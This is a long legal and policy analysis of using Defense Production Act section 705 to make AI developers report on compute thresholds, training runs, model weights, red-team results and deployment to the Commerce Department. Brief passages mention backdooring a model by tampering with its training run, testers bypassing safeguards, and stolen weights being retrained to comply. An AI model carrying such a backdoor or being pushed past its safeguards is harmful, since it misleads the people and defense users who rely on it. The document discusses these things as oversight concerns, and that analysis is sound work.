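In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. A judge reviewing an AI survey would therefore decide independently what "administration" of the Act means and whether a red-team question falls within it.

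But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give officials discretion, and words such as "appropriate" can leave an agency some flexibility within limits that the court determines. Section 705 contains that word and also refers to the president's discretion. A court would most likely decide for itself whether safety information can serve the Act's purposes, then give the agency some room in choosing which information it needs. Ward notes law professor Kristen Eichensehr's argument that courts may also continue to give weight to the executive branch's views on national security.

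A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress when the executive branch claims a power of great economic and political significance. The doctrine matters here because the DPA is an old, broadly worded law and AI is an important political issue.

Reporting would cost far less than the policies at issue in the cases that made the doctrine prominent. Ward points out that the student debt cancellation the Court struck down in 2023 would have cost between $469 billion and $519 billion, about ten times the amount involved in its earlier case on evictions. BIS expected AI reporting to take 5,000 hours a year. Even at $1,000 an hour, that would cost $5 million a year, about one ten-thousandth of the amount in the evictions case. This estimate leaves out the value of any trade secrets that leaked, and Mehra argues that compliance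 could also delay products and put US companies at a competitive disadvantage. These losses could be much larger than the cost of the paperwork, but a duty to answer questions does not itself require a delay.

Mehra cites 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, 80 of which became law, as evidence of political significance. The bills show that legislators care about AI regulation in general, but they are weaker evidence that a confidential survey of a few companies is a major question, because the survey would not determine what those companies are allowed to build or sell.

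In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception to it for emergency laws. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs congressional power in tariff ruling* (2026) reported that Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed with each other about how the doctrine works, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) described the doctrine as "more tenuous" after the decision.

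Calling an AI survey a national security measure may not protect it from this doctrine. Still, the reasoning that all six justices accepted is fairly favorable to a survey. IEEPA lets the president "investigate" and "regulate" certain transactions but does not mention tariffs, and the Court refused to read a separate power to tax into the power to regulate. But section 705 expressly gives the president the power to obtain information. The Court also distinguished IEEPA from an older trade law with "sweeping, discretion-conferring language", and section 705 has similar language.

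A duty only to report therefore weakens the major questions objection considerably. The objection would regain some force if an agency used reporting to control what developers do. Bullock supports the 2024 proposal but calls it an important first step in regulating frontier models, and opponents could cite that description as evidence that the proposal's real purpose was regulation. An agency does not regulate merely by collecting facts that Congress might later use to write a law. But if BIS told a developer that it could not release a model until officials were satisfied with its answers, BIS would be claiming a power to approve products, which section 705 does not mention.

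## Deciding who must answer, and when

Section 705 sets no minimum size for the AI companies the government can question. A standing duty to report needs a threshold, because companies have to work out for themselves whether it applies to them. The 2024 proposed rule set one threshold for training runs and another for computing clusters, and used the term "applicable activity" for anything that crossed either one.

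### The two triggers

Under the text in the Federal Register, a company had to email BIS a notice each quarter if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months. The first was conducting a training run that used more than 10^26 computational operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster whose machines were connected by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and whose theoretical peak for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second.

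The network only had to connect the machines "transitively", so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C are in the same cluster. Two halls of chips joined only by slower links would be two clusters, and each might fall below the threshold.

The two triggers apply to different companies. A developer that rents its computing may never acquire a cluster but would have to report its training runs, while a cloud provider might have to report its clusters even if it trains no models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the cluster trigger could apply to quite a few companies that train no frontier model.

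The training trigger applied to "any AI model", but BIS described it as a threshold for dual-use foundation models when explaining the rule, and most of the listed questions concerned only those models. A company training a very large model to drive cars would have had to notify BIS even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. It could then have answered most of the questions by saying it had no dual-use foundation model.

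The rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model sets no minimum amount of computing, so a company that reported one large training run could have received questions about its smaller models too.

BIS could fix the first problem by limiting the trigger to dual-use foundation models, but a company would then have to judge, before training a model, whether it would be dangerous. Requiring notice of every large training run is easier to apply, and BIS could send a much shorter questionnaire to a company whose model is plainly harmless.

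### Covered U.S. persons

The duty to report fell on "covered U.S. persons", a term that includes U.S. citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under U.S. law and any individual located in the United States. A university or nonprofit laboratory that crossed a threshold would also have had to report, because the term is not limited to businesses.

The definition expressly includes a U.S. entity's foreign branches, so an American developer could not avoid reporting by training a model at its London branch. The definition does not mention subsidiaries, though, and a subsidiary incorporated in Britain is a separate legal entity. A French company that owns a cluster in Texas seems to fall outside the definition because it is not organized under U.S. law, although its employees in Texas fall within it. BIS would have needed to settle in a final rule whether such companies must report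 to get a full picture of computing capacity in the United States.

Nearly every American is a covered person, but only someone who crosses a threshold has to do anything. BIS suggests at one point in its explanation that covered persons with nothing to report must confirm this every quarter, but the rule text requires it only after a person has sent a notice.

### Working out the size of a run

A developer can estimate the size of a planned run before it starts. For most language models, the number of operations is approximately

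6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer has to send a notice. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them at a time would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens.

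The rule specified that a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would have put the second run at 6 × 10^25 operations and concluded that it did not have to report.

Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly right for Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 100,000 such chips has a peak of 10^20, exactly the cluster threshold, and one more chip would put it over. Chips never run at their peak for a whole training run. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and passes the training-run threshold of 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company with half as many chips could train the same model in about 58 days, and it would have to report the run but not the cluster.

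### Where the count becomes uncertain

The rule did not say which numerical precision to use. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less exact numbers. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles at 8-bit precision, so about 50,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold. Since the rule refers to the theoretical maximum "for AI training", and developers do train at 8-bit precision, the 8-bit figure seems safer to use. The rule did exclude sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping some calculations.

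BIS's definition of a training run covers later fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, but the rule did not specify whether to add the stages together. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the initial training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Counted as one run, they total 1.2 × 10^26 and cross the threshold, but neither stage crosses it alone. California's 2025 law on frontier models avoids this problem by expressly counting the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Any new federal rule should do the same, or companies could escape it by dividing a run into stages.

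The computation used in reinforcement learning is also hard to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. If a model makes ten attempts for each one it learns from, generation uses about 20 operations for every six used in learning. The attempts probably count under BIS's definition, since the model could not learn without them, but a company could argue that generating them is ordinary use of the model.

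These questions mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act and initial training took up 90–99% of the computing. An article by writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI reported that the computing spent on training models to reason had since been growing about tenfold every three to five months, and could soon make up most of the total. It also described computing that the usual count leaves out, such as training a separate grading model or using a larger model to write training text for a smaller one.

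### The Frontier Model Forum's method

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked BIS to draw on a counting method published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also wanted BIS to follow it. The Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, and leaving out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. It accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

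The Forum allows a developer to calculate the total either with a formula based on the model's design or by multiplying the chip-days used by the chips' peak speed. The results can differ widely. If 100,000 of the chips above run for 20 days at 40% utilization, they perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Multiplying the same chip-days by peak speed gives 1.7 × 10^26, well above it. The Forum suggests the hardware method mainly as a first check, which is sensible because it errs toward reporting. A final rule would still have to specify which figure counts when the two differ.

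The Forum would also leave out versions of a model that the developer discards. This makes sense for estimating how capable the finished model is, since the discarded work is not part of it, but it suits an industrial survey less well. A company that uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations on a model and then abandons it has still shown that it has the chips and staff for a frontier run, and BIS wanted to know about that capacity. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead recommends counting all the computing a project uses, and it describes the Forum as representing industry interests.

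Some critics would abandon computing thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* argued that a model trained with less computing can be more dangerous than a larger one, and asked BIS to base reporting on performance. The premise is correct, but BIS wanted notice up to six months before a training run, when the model's performance cannot yet be measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues more convincingly that regulators should use computing to find models worth a closer look, for example by requiring notification, and then rely on other evidence to decide what to do about them.

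### How many companies would have to report

When BIS made its estimate of zero to 15 companies in September 2024, it said the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in Epoch's dataset to pass that threshold.

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but it estimated that only two exceeded 10^26, and one of those estimates was speculative. It estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could have been above or below the 10^26 threshold. When Epoch infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which companies have crossed the threshold,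 which is a fairly good argument for requiring companies to report it themselves.

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, wrote in May that only a handful of models were thought to have passed 10^26, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* said the same in July. But Sexton relied on Epoch's work from early and mid-2025, so "a handful" is probably out of date. In 2025, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The largest training run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, but developers publish so little about their training that larger ones may well exist.

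The 33 models above 10^25 came from only 12 developers (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), some of which were foreign. Even if the number of models has grown a lot, the number of U.S. companies above the higher threshold may therefore still be within BIS's range, though each would have more runs to report.

The cluster threshold has become outdated faster. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2023 was equivalent to about 103,000 H100s, barely enough to meet the threshold if it had all been in one place. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million. The largest data center Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, is equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. That is about seven times the threshold, and at 40% utilization it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four days.

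Epoch's median projection for 2030 is 235 models above 10^26, many of which would be far behind the frontier by then. BIS expected to update the thresholds over time, as Executive Order 14110 had directed. Now that the order has been revoked, BIS would have to commit itself to updating them. A more recent Trump administration order, which set up a voluntary arrangement for frontier models, has no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. That is more flexible, but under a compulsory rule, a company needs to know in advance whether it has to report.

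### The calendar for one training run

Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to cover activities planned for the following six months. In its explanation, BIS also mentions activities during the quarter just ended, and Egan, Simon and colleagues, in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, read the notices as covering both periods.

Suppose a company plans a run that starts on September 1 and ends on November 30. The January notice covers plans only up to July 15, so the run first appears in the April notice. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions or review the answers. If BIS acts on the same day each time, the schedule looks like this:

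| Date | What the company files |
| --- | --- |
| April 15 | First notice, with the run planned |
| May 15 | Answers to BIS's questions (30 days) |
| May 29 | Revised answers, if the first were incomplete (14 days) |
| June 5 | Replies to any clarifying questions (7 days) |
| July 15 | Second notice, with the run still planned |
| October 15 | Third notice, with the run under way |
| January 15 | Fourth notice, covering the quarter in which the run ended |
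| April 15 to October 15 of the following year | Seven quarterly affirmations that there is nothing to report |

A three-month run therefore leads to 11 quarterly filings over two and a half years. BIS could also send new questions after each of the four notices, although it said that companies with no changes could send a simple notification. A frontier developer would rarely reach the affirmations, because it would usually be planning another large run before the seven quarters ended.

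The company would complete its first round of answers almost three months before training began. At that point it could describe its plans and its security, but it would have no test results for the new model. BIS would need at least one report after training to learn what the model could do.

The deadlines would be shortest when BIS wanted corrections. If a company's revised answers were still incomplete, it would get another 14 days to fix them, and BIS could repeat this indefinitely. The rule mentioned extensions only for clarifying questions, which had a seven-day deadline.

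It was less clear whether companies had to keep reporting clusters they already had. "Acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster triggers the requirement, so on the plain text a company that bought a cluster last year and has not changed it has nothing new to report. But BIS said in its explanation that companies must keep filing for as long as they meet the reporting requirements, and the 2023 order covered anyone who merely possessed a cluster. SIIA asked BIS whether clusters in continuous use needed ongoing reports. CCIA wanted companies to be able to simply confirm that a model or cluster was still operating instead of giving the details again, which would resolve the problem with almost no extra work for BIS.

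### The burden and how often to report

BIS estimated that reporting would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 83 hours per company each quarter. All three trade associations that commented on this figure thought it was too low. CCIA said it "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA said that, in its members' experience, quarterly reporting took considerably longer.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) makes the most specific objection. The Chamber, which had surveyed its members, said a response would require work from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who support them. Divided among those five groups, 83 hours is less than 17 hours each, or about two working days a quarter. That time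 has to cover finding the records, writing the answers, getting them approved and dealing with BIS's follow-up questions. For a company with several large runs, 83 hours does look too low.

None of the associations offered an alternative number, though, and BIS did not explain how it had reached 5,000. Even if the true burden were ten times higher, each company would need 3,333 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees, which a company that can afford a 10^26 run can also afford. SIIA's concern about start-ups is also weak, since few of them would come near either threshold. A stronger objection is that the work would fall on a few specialists at short notice, perhaps in the middle of a training run.

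CCIA and SIIA proposed reporting once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted it only once. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions, which would leave very little time to spare on a quarterly schedule. A company that received questions on April 15 would have until June 14 to answer, and a correction and a clarification could extend the exchange to July 5, ten days before the next notice. A 60-day deadline works much better with reports every six months.

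BIS wanted quarterly notices so that its information would be timely, and annual notices would make it much less so. If notices were due each April and still covered only the next six months, a company could decide in November to train a model, finish it in December and not tell BIS until April. Quarterly notices leave a smaller gap. A company that decides on April 16 to start a run in May would not report it until July 15, when the run might already be over. It would be better to require a short notice before any large run begins and a full report once or twice a year. BIS would get earlier warning, and companies would have to assemble detailed answers less often.

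Quarterly reporting is also less unusual than it was in 2024. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets out in writing, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A developer that already reports to California each quarter would struggle to argue that the frequency alone is unreasonable. But it could fairly object that California asks for a summary on one subject and lets the company propose a different schedule, while BIS would have sent open-ended questions with a 30-day deadline.

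## Choosing the questions: development, ownership, testing and deployment

BIS would have sent a company a questionnaire after receiving its notice. Proposed section 702.7(b)(2) listed four topics for the questions: training and other development work, the ownership and protection of model weights, the results of red-team tests, and "other information" about safety or national security. The list did not include deployment, meaning the release and use of a finished model.

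BIS took the four topics from Executive Order 14110, but the DPA limits what it may ask. BIS can therefore stay within a topic and still ask for more than section 705 allows. The most important consideration for any question is which decision under the Act the answer would inform.

### A list with no outer limit

Under the Federal Register text, BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the four topics, so BIS would have had to cover all four and could also have asked about others. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) describes the topics as ones the questions "could include", which is a little too loose because covering them would not have been optional.

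BIS had a practical reason to want this freedom. None of the four topics mentions computing clusters, even though acquiring one triggers the duty to report. To ask a cloud provider where its clusters were and how powerful, as the 2023 order required, BIS would have needed either the open-ended wording or a broad reading of the "other information" topic. The open-ended wording also allowed the questions about staff, suppliers and finances that appear in most industrial base surveys.

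An open list is worse for companies than a closed one because they cannot refuse a question by showing that its topic is not listed. Suppose BIS asked a developer about its licensing deals for training data. To refuse, the developer would have to show that licensing has nothing to do with administering the DPA, or that the question exceeds the scope officials had defined for the inquiry. BIS might answer that a copyright lawsuit could take a model off the market and leave a defense supplier without it. That justification is thin, but it shows how easily an agency can find one when it does not have to name its subjects in advance.

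The wording also made the proposal harder to comment on, because the public could respond to the topics but not to questions BIS had not yet written. The Center for AI Policy supported the proposal, and its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* backed the quarterly schedule but suggested that BIS clarify in the final rule what information companies would have to provide.

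### Training and its protection

The first topic covers ongoing and planned work on "training, developing, or producing" dual-use foundation models, including measures to protect a training run from sophisticated attackers.

BIS could ask how many training runs above the threshold a company plans to start in the next six months, and whose clusters it will use. This resembles asking a manufacturer about its production plans. The best defense-related reason for asking is to ensure that models are available to military suppliers. If the answers showed that most developers depended on the same cloud provider, for example, the government might consider using Title III to pay for more capacity elsewhere.

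BIS also has good grounds to ask what prevents an intruder or a disloyal employee from altering the training data or code. Someone who tampered with a training run could teach the model to misbehave whenever it sees a particular phrase, and every product built on the model might have the same flaw. BIS could ask how the company would detect such a change and when it last tested its defenses.

It is harder to say how much BIS may ask about training methods. BIS wanted to know how developers train models to respond to different kinds of input, to judge the models' reliability. A general description would serve that purpose, such as that the company trains the model on deliberately noisy images or rewards it for refusing to help with pathogens. The exact mix of data, the code and the settings would add little. An official deciding whether a military supplier can rely on a model would learn more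 from its test results, and those details are probably the company's most valuable secret after the weights. BIS would have a better case for asking where the training data came from if it suspected that an adversary had planted some of it.

The duty to notify covered plans for the next six months, but this topic sets no time limit on "planned" activities, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could ask about training runs several years away. The answers might help the government anticipate shortages of chips or electricity, though they would be little more than guesses. In another survey, BIS told companies that it understood forecasts to be speculative and for aggregate, statistical purposes. That would reassure AI developers less, because BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report. If one of them planned half of all new capacity, even the total would reveal a lot about its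 plans.

### Who owns the weights and who holds them

The second topic is the "ownership and possession" of model weights and the measures that protect them. Owning a company, owning its weights and holding a copy of them are different things. Suppose a foreign fund owns a tenth of a US developer. The developer owns the weights, meaning that it controls who has the right to use them. A cloud company stores them on its servers, and a bank runs a licensed copy in its own data center. The cloud company and the bank possess the weights but do not own them, while the fund neither owns nor possesses them. The developer's ordinary customers don't possess them either, because they only send requests to a server and get answers back.

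BIS could ask which organizations hold a complete copy of a model's weights, where each copy is, and how many people can make another without someone else's approval. The strongest reason for these questions is to prepare for hostile use, since a thief needs only one copy and would look for the least protected. BIS would need to define possession carefully, because a backup service might store encrypted weights without having the key and so be unable to run the model. An agency concerned about misuse should ask who holds a usable copy.

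METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, suggested a checklist of security measures in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). Developers would report which measures they had adopted from each of the five security levels in a RAND report on protecting weights. BIS could then compare companies without collecting a map of every network. Requiring complete network diagrams and a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would be much harder to defend, because BIS could usually judge a company's security from less, and a collection of every developer's weak points would be an attractive target for spies.

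A question about who owns the developer falls outside this topic, so BIS would have to rely on the "other information" topic or the open-ended wording. It could argue that a foreign owner might cut off a defense supplier or press the developer for a copy of its model weights. That argument supports asking about large shareholders and anyone with a right to see technical information, but not about every employee who owns stock.

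BIS also administers export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and questions about weights could easily serve both that work and the DPA. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, even showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Mayer Brown thought BIS intended the reports to help it see activity that might warrant further licensing controls on AI. A list of foreign employees with access to the weights would help BIS write such controls. But section 705 covers information for administering the DPA, so a company would have a good objection if export control were the only reason for the question. The objection would be much weaker if BIS also had a real DPA purpose, such as finding out how easily a hostile government could obtain the weights.

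In its explanation of the proposal, BIS said that cluster owners had the order's first three model-related obligations only to the extent that they developed dual-use foundation models themselves. The rule text doesn't include this limit, and BIS would have sent questions on all four topics to anyone who gave notice. A cloud company might therefore have to answer questions about weights that it stores for a customer. The developer is a better source for those answers, because the cloud company may not know which of the customer's files are weights, and its contract may forbid it to look.

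#### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The Center for Data Innovation objected that open-source projects, which may have many informal contributors, often have no clear owner or possessor. When a large company trains and publishes a model, ownership is usually clear, but nobody can list everyone who possesses a downloaded copy. Once the weights are public, measures to keep them secret serve no purpose.

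BIS would have to ask different questions before and after a company publishes a model. Before publication, security against theft still matters, particularly if the company might decide not to publish because of its test results. After publication, BIS could ask whether the company gives downloaders a way to confirm that nobody has altered their copy, which would matter to a defense supplier that used the model.

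The Center for Data Innovation also worried that reporting would discourage informal contributors. That worry seems overstated when one company trains the model, because a volunteer who later improves the code has not conducted a training run above the threshold. It is more reasonable when many people pool their computers for a single run, since the rule does not specify which of them is conducting it.

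### Red-team results and safeguards

The third topic covers a model's results in "relevant" red-team tests and the steps the company took in response. It applies to any "developed" dual-use foundation model, so it includes unreleased models.

The rule text does not define "relevant". BIS's explanation listed the dangerous capabilities it meant, from help with biological weapons to self-replication, but METR pointed out that the list was missing from the rule itself and wanted to add it. This would have usefully narrowed the topic, because the rule's definition of red-teaming also includes looking for discriminatory outputs. Testing whether a model ranks job applicants unfairly would count as red-teaming under that definition, but it has no obvious connection to national defense.

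A better question is whether the model helps people plan a biological attack. A developer can test this by giving the model to one group of participants and comparing their work with that of a group without it. METR suggested that BIS also ask how experienced the participants were, how much time they had, and whether the tested version would refuse harmful requests. The last detail matters because a model that refuses may appear harmless even though someone who stole its weights could train it to comply.

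BIS could also ask how many of a set of hacking tasks the model solved and how often testers got past its safeguards. METR noticed a mistake in the wording about safeguards, which referred to measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests. If the test measures how well a model can help design a weapon, better performance means the model is more dangerous.

The level of detail in reported test results affects what BIS can learn. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) gives an example in which a model makes 100 biology experts 10% better at developing a weapon on average, although ten improve by 20% and another ten don't improve at all. Reporting only the average would hide the results of the ten experts who benefited most, which may be the best guide to what a capable attacker could do.

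The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted BIS to collect all the raw data or, where a company could not share it, at least the range and distribution of results. The distribution would usually be enough to decide, for example, whether to spend more on vaccine production. BIS should request a complete transcript only for a specific reason, such as doubts about how the company scored an alarming result, because the transcript might contain instructions for making a weapon.

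Whether BIS could order a company to run new tests is less clear. Its explanation referred to tests "the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for biological risk could presumably have answered that it had no results. Section 705 allows the government to require reports, and BIS could point out that ordinary surveys also require companies to calculate figures they have never compiled. That argument is plausible for an automated test that takes a few hours, but much weaker for an experiment that requires recruiting 100 biologists, because the company would then be doing research for the government rather than reporting what it knows.

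### The "other information" topic

The fourth topic covers any other information about the "safety and reliability" of dual-use foundation models, as well as "activities or risks" that present national security concerns. The text does not limit these activities or risks to dual-use foundation models, or even to AI, so a literal reading could include a developer's office lease in China.

The second part also uses "national security", which the rule does not define, instead of "national defense", which the DPA defines. The two overlap a great deal, but something can worry a security official without being connected to a program under the Act. BIS would have to find that connection before asking about it.

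Under the first part, BIS could reasonably ask how often a model gives a different answer when someone rewords a request, whether a known fault has affected a defense supplier, and whether the company has removed any safeguards since its last report. The answers would help officials judge where a military product can rely on the model.

A request to describe any risk of national security concern is too broad. A developer's staff may have raised hundreds of possible risks, many of them remote, and the company would have to guess which ones officials had in mind. It would also have trouble knowing when its answer was complete. Since BIS could keep sending back incomplete answers, even a cooperative company would have extra work because of the vague wording.

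Some questions about the future are easier to justify than others. In *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting*, Palisade Research proposed that companies estimate when they or others would develop models with dangerous capabilities. A company's forecast for its own next model could help the government prepare, because the company knows what it is building. Its opinion of a competitor's progress is much less valuable, and BIS could ask the competitor instead. METR suggested requesting any internal surveys of how much employees expected AI progress to speed up over the next year. Such a survey might give early warning, but it records opinions rather than measuring what a model can do.

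### Deployment questions

"Producing" a model probably does not include releasing it. A factory has produced a truck once the truck is finished, whether or not anyone buys it. The agency must therefore ask about deployment mainly under the "other information" topic, or under the part of the red-team topic about safety measures, since a limited release can be one of those measures. The weights topic covers deployment only when the company gives someone else a copy of the weights.

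#### Release plans

BIS could ask when a company expects to release a model and who will get it first. If the model has shown it can find serious software vulnerabilities, advance notice would give the government time to protect critical infrastructure. The release date would also help defense suppliers plan, although they could get it from the company's sales staff.

HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations, while it evaluated security concerns. An agency could use Section 705 to make a company disclose its release plan, but not to make the company change it. Questions about the expected release date and the safeguards are therefore easier to defend than a question asking the company to justify releasing the model at all. Questions about prices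 and advertising plans have even less to do with defense.

Another agency may already have a developer's release plans. In August 2026, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* asked BIS for the text of a voluntary framework for disclosure and review before release. If a developer has given its plans to another agency under such a framework, section 705 requires officials to check whether that information is adequate before demanding it again.

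#### Customers

An agency has good support for asking which defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure use a model, and for what. The answers would show how many military products depend on one developer and what would happen if its model failed. A request for the whole customer list would also cover schools and restaurants, whose use of the model has no evident bearing on defense.

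The developer may not know the answer, since some customers buy access through a cloud company or another firm's software. BIS could ask the defense contractors instead. Section 705 covers "any person", and the Commerce Department's 2011 telecommunications survey asked companies about equipment they had bought.

#### Internal use of unreleased models

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. BIS could ask whether such a model can access the company's model weights or change its training code. The answers would help officials assess the security of the models that defense suppliers use, because an unreliable model with broad access could damage other models or expose their weights. In a study of industrial capacity, BIS could also reasonably ask how much the model speeds up the company's AI research.

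The defense purpose does not justify asking about every internal use of a model. A model that summarizes meetings has little relevance to defense unless the meetings concern defense work. BIS would also have to check whether the summaries of internal use that large developers already send California contain adequate data. If those summaries do not describe a model's access to training systems in enough detail, BIS could ask for the missing facts.

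#### Incidents after release

BIS could ask about cases in which someone used a released model to attack critical infrastructure or bypassed its safeguards to get help with a weapon. These cases are arguably better evidence of hostile use than red-team results, because they are real attempts. BIS could also ask about failures that disrupted a defense supplier's product.

A demand for every complaint or harmful conversation would be too broad. Most complaints would have no bearing on defense, and the records could contain a lot of personal information. The company could instead report the number of serious cases, what happened in each, and what it changed afterward.

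### What the 2024 survey asked

The January 2024 survey is the closest thing to a real example of these questions. BIS has said that it collected information covered by the order's section on frontier models and large clusters. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at an event around the time BIS issued the survey that it required companies to tell the department each time they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data. The article also lists ownership of training data among the details the order required, but that seems to be a mistake, because the order's wording, which BIS reproduced in its proposal, refers to ownership of model weights.

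The White House was no more specific in a statement quoted by Fox News, which said Commerce had compelled developers to report "vital information", including AI safety test results (Norman-Diamond, 2024). LawAI, writing before BIS published its proposal, found no further details of the requirements.

The best clues come from a trade association. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) commented on the proposed rule but also suggested changes to the survey, and its remarks imply a good deal about the questions:

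- SIIA called the "set of benchmarks collected to assess general performance" an area of the survey that would need updating. BIS therefore seems to have asked for scores on standard tests of overall ability as well as tests for dangerous capabilities.
- It wanted the questions about model evaluations to specify the right unwanted behaviors, which suggests that BIS had named some behaviors and that SIIA thought the choice could be better.
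- It said that outside evaluators were not usually in a position to decide whether a model was suitable for deployment. BIS had probably asked what evaluators concluded, or what role they played in the decision.
- It wanted less emphasis on a "pause" in development or deployment and more on whether a company had put the right safeguards in place. BIS may have asked what test results would make a company stop.
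- It asked for more open-ended answers to some questions, so the form probably included yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

These are inferences, because SIIA does not reproduce any questions and some of its comments might concern questions it expected in a later survey. Still, its remarks about pauses and outside evaluators suggest that BIS was already asking about deployment decisions in 2024, even though the order did not list deployment as a separate topic.

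A question about when a company would pause, for example, needs careful wording. BIS could ask for the company's existing policy, because a developer that might withdraw or delay a model is a less certain supplier. But if BIS asked the company to commit to a pause, it would be trying to control the company's conduct.

The exact wording, the list of recipients and the companies' answers remain unknown. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes the recipients only as "select companies". It is also unclear whether BIS asked about customers or internal use, and what it did with the information.

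The public may be able to see more of the questions than of the answers. Holmes's *AI disclosures* (2024) requested the companies' submissions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency, in July 2024. Such submissions are hard to obtain because section 705(d) bars officials from releasing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. That protection doesn't cover a blank questionnaire, which contains no information obtained under section 705. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directed readers of its proposal to a public database of background materials and earlier surveys conducted under its general clearance. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a BIS supporting document for that clearance, lists a "Frontier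 Artificial Intelligence Assessment", which is probably the January survey.

### Whether the power reaches the model itself

Every question so far is a request for information about a model. The government might instead want to test the model itself, particularly if it doubted the company's answers. Section 705 allows officials to inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The section does not mention software or model weights, and its wording could be read broadly to include them or narrowly to exclude them.

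The broad reading covers weights because they are valuable property that a company keeps on its premises. They are also a record in a loose sense, since they store what the model learned in training. The government could argue that an inspector would learn almost nothing from looking at billions of numbers, so a useful inspection must include running the model. Inspecting a machine often means watching it work, and the 2003 sentence on industry studies lets agencies assess an industry's "capabilities".

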